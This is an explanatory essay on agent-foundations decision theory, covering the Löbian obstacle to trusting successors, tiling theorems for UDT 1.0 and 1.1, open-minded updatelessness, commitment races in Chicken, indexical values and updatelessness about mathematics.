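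An agent can keep to all its plans and still fail to tile. A sophisticated agent, for example, never abandons a plan, because it adopts only plans it expects to carry out. But in the discussion of the essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Dai points out that such an agent would rewrite itself before Omega tosses the coin in counterfactual mugging, so that it pays if the coin lands heads.

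### Trusting a successor by proof

The earliest work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. *Working through a small tiling result* gives a simple example. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. We want the program, its successors, their successors and so on to accept the chocolate.

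A program is "good" if it accepts the chocolate and so does every other program in any chain of accepted successors that starts with it, however long. The obvious design accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor only if it finds a proof that the successor is good.

This program can't accept an exact copy of itself. To prove that the copy is good, it would have to prove that the copy accepts only good successors. For every program Y, that means proving:

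"If there is a proof that Y is good, then Y is good."

Suppose Y refuses chocolate. If the program could prove this sentence about Y, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that Y is good. But it can easily prove that Y is not good, so its axioms would contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the program never finds the proof it needs, and it rejects its copy.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent could instead accept a successor with weaker axioms, because it can prove that the successor's proofs are correct, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

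*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses some ways around the obstacle. The agent could let its successor prove theorems but not act, so it never has to vouch in advance for the successor's decisions. The paper also describes two constructions of infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of proving power.

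A simpler repair for the chocolate program is to change the definition of "good". A program now counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. The copy meets this condition because it accepts a successor only when it has such a proof, so the program accepts its copy. The program still can't show that whatever it proves is true, but it no longer has to. The repair is fragile, because the program would reject a successor that required only a proof that such a proof exists.

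Demski has lost interest in this approach. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, he explains that results about probability seem strong enough and need less suspicious-looking solutions. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A reader of the chocolate post similarly suggested accepting a small chance of failure that shrinks with each generation. If the chance is 0.5% for the first successor, 0.25% for the next, and halves with each one after that, the chance that any of them ever fails is at most 1%. The post's author replied that we would then need a reason to trust the probabilities.

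### The theorem for UDT 1.1

Demski and colleagues prove their first theorem for UDT 1.1, which uses its prior to choose a complete policy. In their model, a self-modifying action overwrites one or more entries in the agent's policy. For each such action, there is another that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to alter them.

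To find a policy's effective policy, we replace each self-modifying action with its double and write the entries it would have forced directly into the table. We repeat this until no self-modifying actions are left. Here is the result for an agent with a day's notice of Newcomb's problem:

| | Today | Tomorrow, facing the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Rewrite tomorrow's entry as "one box" | Take both boxes |
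| Effective policy | Pretend to rewrite it | Take one box |

An agent with either policy will take one box tomorrow. The theorem assumes policy fairness, which means two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Newcomb's problem satisfies this assumption if the predictor responds only to how many boxes the agent will take, not to how it came to take them.

The proof is short:

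1. Take any policy that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy includes none, and is one of the policies the agent could choose.
3. By policy fairness, the two have the same expected utility.
4. So the agent can always do equally well without modifying itself, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that does.

An agent that follows causal decision theory can't use this argument because it doesn't choose tomorrow's response today. If it only pretends to rewrite itself, it will recalculate tomorrow and take both boxes.

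The word "strictly" allows for ties, so the agent might still modify itself when it gains nothing by doing so. The policy fairness assumption also excludes some ordinary reasons for a rewrite, such as making the same choices faster or with less electricity, because it gives those savings no value. The theorem therefore covers only rewrites that change what the agent does.

Demski and colleagues are not very satisfied with this result, because a single calculation selects the whole policy and the agent at one time never really has to trust itself at another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed that a tiling result should cover agents that do new thinking in each new situation, which they called the Vingean principle. The earlier agent may then be unable to predict what the later one will do, and must base its trust on general facts about how the later agent decides.

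The same objection applies to reflective oracles, an earlier device that lets an idealised agent look up the output of any computation, including its own. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski observes that trusting someone is easy if you can foresee everything they will do, but such foresight is not at all realistic.

### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better, because an agent using it considers each response separately while uncertain about the others. But the agent sometimes wants to rewrite itself. In the game with two buttons, it gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. Suppose the agent is on its first turn, is 90% sure that it will press red on its second, and can rewire itself now.

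- Press green: 0.1 × $10 = $1
- Press red: 0.9 × $5 = $4.50
- Press green and force itself to press green next time: $10

The button-pressing agent strictly prefers to rewire itself. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming policy coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses must also look at least as good as the agent's own response when judged individually. The button-pressing agent violates policy coordination because always pressing green is best overall, but pressing green looks worse on each turn.

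If we assume policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But assuming policy coordination nearly amounts to assuming the conclusion, because it means assuming that the agent considers its own decisions good. The agent's trust in itself comes from that assumption, not from how it makes decisions.

Their third theorem replaces these two assumptions with five others:

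- **Limited self-modification:** a rewrite changes exactly one response, which must be to some other observation, and it can't force further rewrites.
- **Fine-grained fairness:** rewriting is worth the same as pretending to rewrite when the agent would give the forced response anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax:** the agent expects at least as much from "whichever later response belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair of responses it could name.
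- **Action coordination:** the later response that UDT 1.0 will pick by itself is the one that belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will do as a result.

Suppose the agent considers a rewrite that would force a certain response later. By fine-grained fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to rewrite and then giving that response, which can't be worth more than the best pair of responses. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well if it acts well now and later gives whichever response belongs to the best pair. By action coordination, UDT 1.0 will pick that response, and the agent knows it follows UDT 1.0. So some ordinary action is worth at least as much as the rewrite.

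Here the agent does trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. But it must estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

The limit on self-modification is also severe, since an agent that replaced its whole decision rule would change many responses at once. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this limit, but not remove it for agents that learn, because such an agent can never finish observing the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

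### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with the right decision theory can still have a reason to modify itself if it has faults, and every real agent has faults. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* suggested the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly until someone alters its code so that it plays slightly worse. If the program understood its own code and could edit it, it would have a reason to reverse the change.

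Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. Any action may have some chance, in the agent's own estimate, of disrupting its later computation, as when a robot might damage its memory while carrying something heavy. According to working notes by abramdemski (2025), the idea began when Scott Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by adding "communication" between instances of UDT. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he considers the finished paper an incremental improvement.

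A 2026 draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, extends the third theorem to agents that misjudge the value of their later choices. If the agent's estimate can be wrong by up to ε, a rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. Mistakes about which action its own rule will pick add to this bound, but the proof doesn't magnify any of these errors.

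The agent in the draft learns by testing hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and predicts a reward. Under certain conditions, its average error over all rounds shrinks towards zero. Errors can still continue forever if they become rare enough. Suppose an agent makes an error of 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and no error in between. Over the first 10,000 rounds it makes 100 errors, so its average error is 0.01, and the average keeps falling. An error in just one of those rounds could lead the agent to prefer a permanent rewrite.

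One of the remaining conditions is that the agent's response to one observation gives it no information about its response to another. The draft shows why with a small table, in which the agent gives one response now and another later:

| | Later response is X | Later response is Y |
|---|---|---|
| Respond with A now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Respond with B now | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B by 0.1 whichever response the agent gives later. But suppose the agent believes it will respond with Y if it chooses A and with X if it chooses B. Then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8, so it chooses B. The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the agent's own later response in place of the prediction.

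The draft offers two ways to do without this condition. The first requires only that the agent's actual response be the best whichever response comes later, but this no longer guarantees that the agent finds the best policy overall. The second requires the agent to explore, so that it learns the value of the combinations by trying them. An agent that expected a trial to reduce its utility might then want to remove this requirement, so a full tiling result would have to cover that change too.

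### A prior that stays fixed

An agent can lack any incentive to change its policy even when the policy is bad. UDT 1.1 keeps whichever policy is best under its prior, and the theorem holds however poor the prior is.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent has to consider No-mega, who gives $100 to those who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent hasn't thought much about this and initially assigns a 40% chance to meeting No-mega and a 60% chance to meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth 0.6 × $45 = $27, and refusing is worth 0.4 × $100 = $40, so it refuses. Later it works out that 1% would have been a sensible figure for No-mega, which would make paying worth $44.55 and refusing worth $1. But the agent still judges policies by its original prior, so it keeps refusing.

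Demski and colleagues expect this to be a serious problem for any agent with limited computing power. They work with logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves those probabilities over time. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation, so a commitment based on them would be more or less arbitrary.

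One proposed remedy is open-minded updatelessness, which LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. In the example, the agent would lower the probability from 40% to 1% after thinking the matter through. It still wouldn't use Omega's arrival to rule out No-mega, or the coin's landing heads to rule out tails, so it would pay.

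This can bring back an incentive to self-modify. Under the original 40% prior, paying is worth $13 less than refusing, so an agent that judged by that prior and foresaw the revision would spend up to $13 to prevent it. It has no such reason if it already believes that the right prior is the one it would reach by thinking. Demski describes this as aligning the agent with an unknown prior, by analogy with ordinary updatelessness, which aligns it with a known one.

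Even then, an agent may have specific reasons to expect that staying open-minded will hurt it, for instance because others will punish open-mindedness. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* defends the remedy but accepts that it can recommend its own abandonment in such cases.

### Racing to commit

Other agents often give such reasons. In the game of Chicken, two players each choose whether to yield or stand firm. Suppose the payoffs for one player are these, and the other's mirror them:

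| | Other yields | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2 | 1 |
| Stand firm | 3 | −10 |

Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes HawkBot, a program that always stands firm. An agent that predicts its opponent would yield to HawkBot wants to turn itself into HawkBot and collect 3. The opponent wants to do the same, and if both do it, each gets −10. Whoever commits first has the advantage, so each has a reason to commit before learning much about the other. Researchers call this a commitment race.

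An updateless agent needn't rewrite itself to take part, since it already acts as it would have committed itself to act. Let q be its prior probability that the opponent will yield to an agent that always stands firm. Always standing firm is then worth

3q − 10(1 − q) = 13q − 10

Suppose the agent also thinks that if its choice depends on what the opponent does, the opponent will exploit this by standing firm, leaving the agent with 1. The agent will then prefer to always stand firm if q is above 11/13, or about 85%. If two agents both start with q at 90%, both will stand firm and get −10. Neither will want to change its policy, even after reading the other's code.

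Martín Soto concludes that updatelessness leaves most strategic problems unsolved. Letting a later action depend on new information helps the agent respond well to some opponents but lets others exploit it. No single rule for when to allow this dependence works for every set of beliefs, so agents with different priors may adopt conflicting policies.

Yudkowsky objected to parts of the essay that describe updateless agents as afraid of information. He said an updateless agent can learn anything safely, because it reacts to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the caricature was only for illustration. Soto's argument is about whether the prior lets information affect the agent's actions, not whether the agent acquires the information.

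They also disagree about whether very intelligent agents would avoid such clashes. Soto says Yudkowsky expects such agents to find an outcome where no one could do better without someone else doing worse. Soto doubts this, because greater intelligence also makes each agent better at finding ways to take a larger share. He compares the problem to trying to beat a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve.

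Another commenter proposes that agents should update on the results of their own computations but not on their observations. Such an agent is never worse off for thinking clearly. If it works out from the opponent's code that the opponent will stand firm, it yields and gets 1 instead of −10. But an opponent that can predict this has an incentive to stand firm, so the agent would want to turn itself into HawkBot before doing the calculation. The commenter accepts this drawback and suggests that the agent could commit itself by other means, such as building another agent. Soto answers that the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much, so it might choose badly.

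Dai describes another difficulty about groups in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Suppose 90% of a population are updateless agents, 10% are causal agents, and nobody can tell which is which. Each agent plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma against a randomly chosen opponent. Both players get 5 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. The updateless agents cooperate, because most of their opponents reason as they do.

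- Updateless agent: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5
- Causal agent: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5

An updateless agent still calculates that it has no incentive to switch, because if it switched, the others like it would switch too, and everyone would get 1. But a programmer who wanted to add one successful agent to this population should make it a causal one.

### Copies that care only about themselves

In the same post, Dai writes that he is no longer sure whether UDT is on the right track. He thinks its supporters might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as evidence that decision theory is harder than anyone had realised. As far as he knew, none of the problems he lists had a definitive solution when he turned to other work.

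One of them concerns indexical values, which are preferences that refer to "me", "here" or "now". Suppose an agent wants money only for itself. Tonight someone will copy it, and tomorrow a coin toss will select one of the two, who may pay $10 so that the other receives $100. Before the copying, the agent thinks it is equally likely to end up as either one, so a policy of paying is worth $45, as in counterfactual mugging.

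Tomorrow, the one that has to choose will see that paying $10 benefits only someone else. If it still cares only about itself, it will refuse. The agent can foresee the refusal tonight and would pay up to $45 to prevent it.

Dai points out that UDT avoids the problem only by assuming that the agent's preferences don't depend on which person it is. An updateless agent's utility function ranks complete accounts of how the world goes, and such an account doesn't specify which of the people in it is "me". If the function counts both copies' money, the agent pays without having committed itself in advance.

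A self-interested agent could adopt a function like that before the copying, by replacing "my money" with "the money of everyone copied from me". But this is a self-modification, and it changes the agent's goals as well as its decision rule. The timing also matters, much as it does for Son-of-CDT, because two copies that waited until after the copying would each write down a different "me" and go on disagreeing. People seem to have indexical values, and Dai doesn't know what UDT should tell them to do.

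Dai has a related doubt about anthropic reasoning, which concerns how confident you should be that you are one observer rather than another. UDT replaces these questions with questions about how much the agent cares about each observer. Dai asks whether that is right, and where such preferences would come from.

### Being updateless about mathematics

Suppose Omega makes the same offer but replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, with even standing for heads and odd for tails. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each result a 50% chance, so a policy of paying is again worth $45. The agent then calculates that the digit is even. Unlike the coin, which might have landed the other way, the digit could not have been odd.

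To keep paying, the agent must judge its policy by beliefs it held before the calculation. It is hard to say how far back the agent should go. If it set aside everything it had ever worked out, it would be relying on the arbitrary early beliefs that Demski and colleagues warn about.

They suggest that the agent should act on what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to. It can divide its expected utility into branches, one for each thing it might learn:

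E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o)

Here φ is the supposition that the agent responds in a certain way, and each o is something it might learn. If the agent's response in one branch has almost no effect on how likely the branches are or on what happens in the others, it can treat what it has learned as settled. This is true of most calculations. In the example with π, the agent's response to an even digit determines what it receives if the digit is odd, so the agent pays.

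It is not yet clear what the branches would be. With coins, the agent has a list of possible observations, but thinking gradually changes its beliefs as a whole, so a policy would have to specify an action for every possible set of beliefs. A sentence listing all the agent's current probabilities would be far longer than any sentence the agent has assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules that give such sentences sensible probabilities. Soto and Demski worked out a version of UDT for logical induction in 2023, but Demski and colleagues say it is not a very good one and didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

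Updating on all computations would be simpler, and thinking would no longer be a disadvantage in a commitment race. But an agent that did this would refuse to pay Omega once it knew the digit. If it heard about the offer before calculating the digit, it would therefore pay up to $45 to bind itself, for the same reason that an ordinary evidential agent would before a coin toss.

The commenter who favours this approach accepts the loss, since offers that depend on digits of π must be rare. Soto replies that bargaining may often have the same structure, because each side works out what the other would have done if it had reasoned differently. He also doubts there is a sharp line between observing and computing. The commenter thinks the line is clear enough for an agent that has a prior over possible universes and a defined channel through which it observes its own universe.
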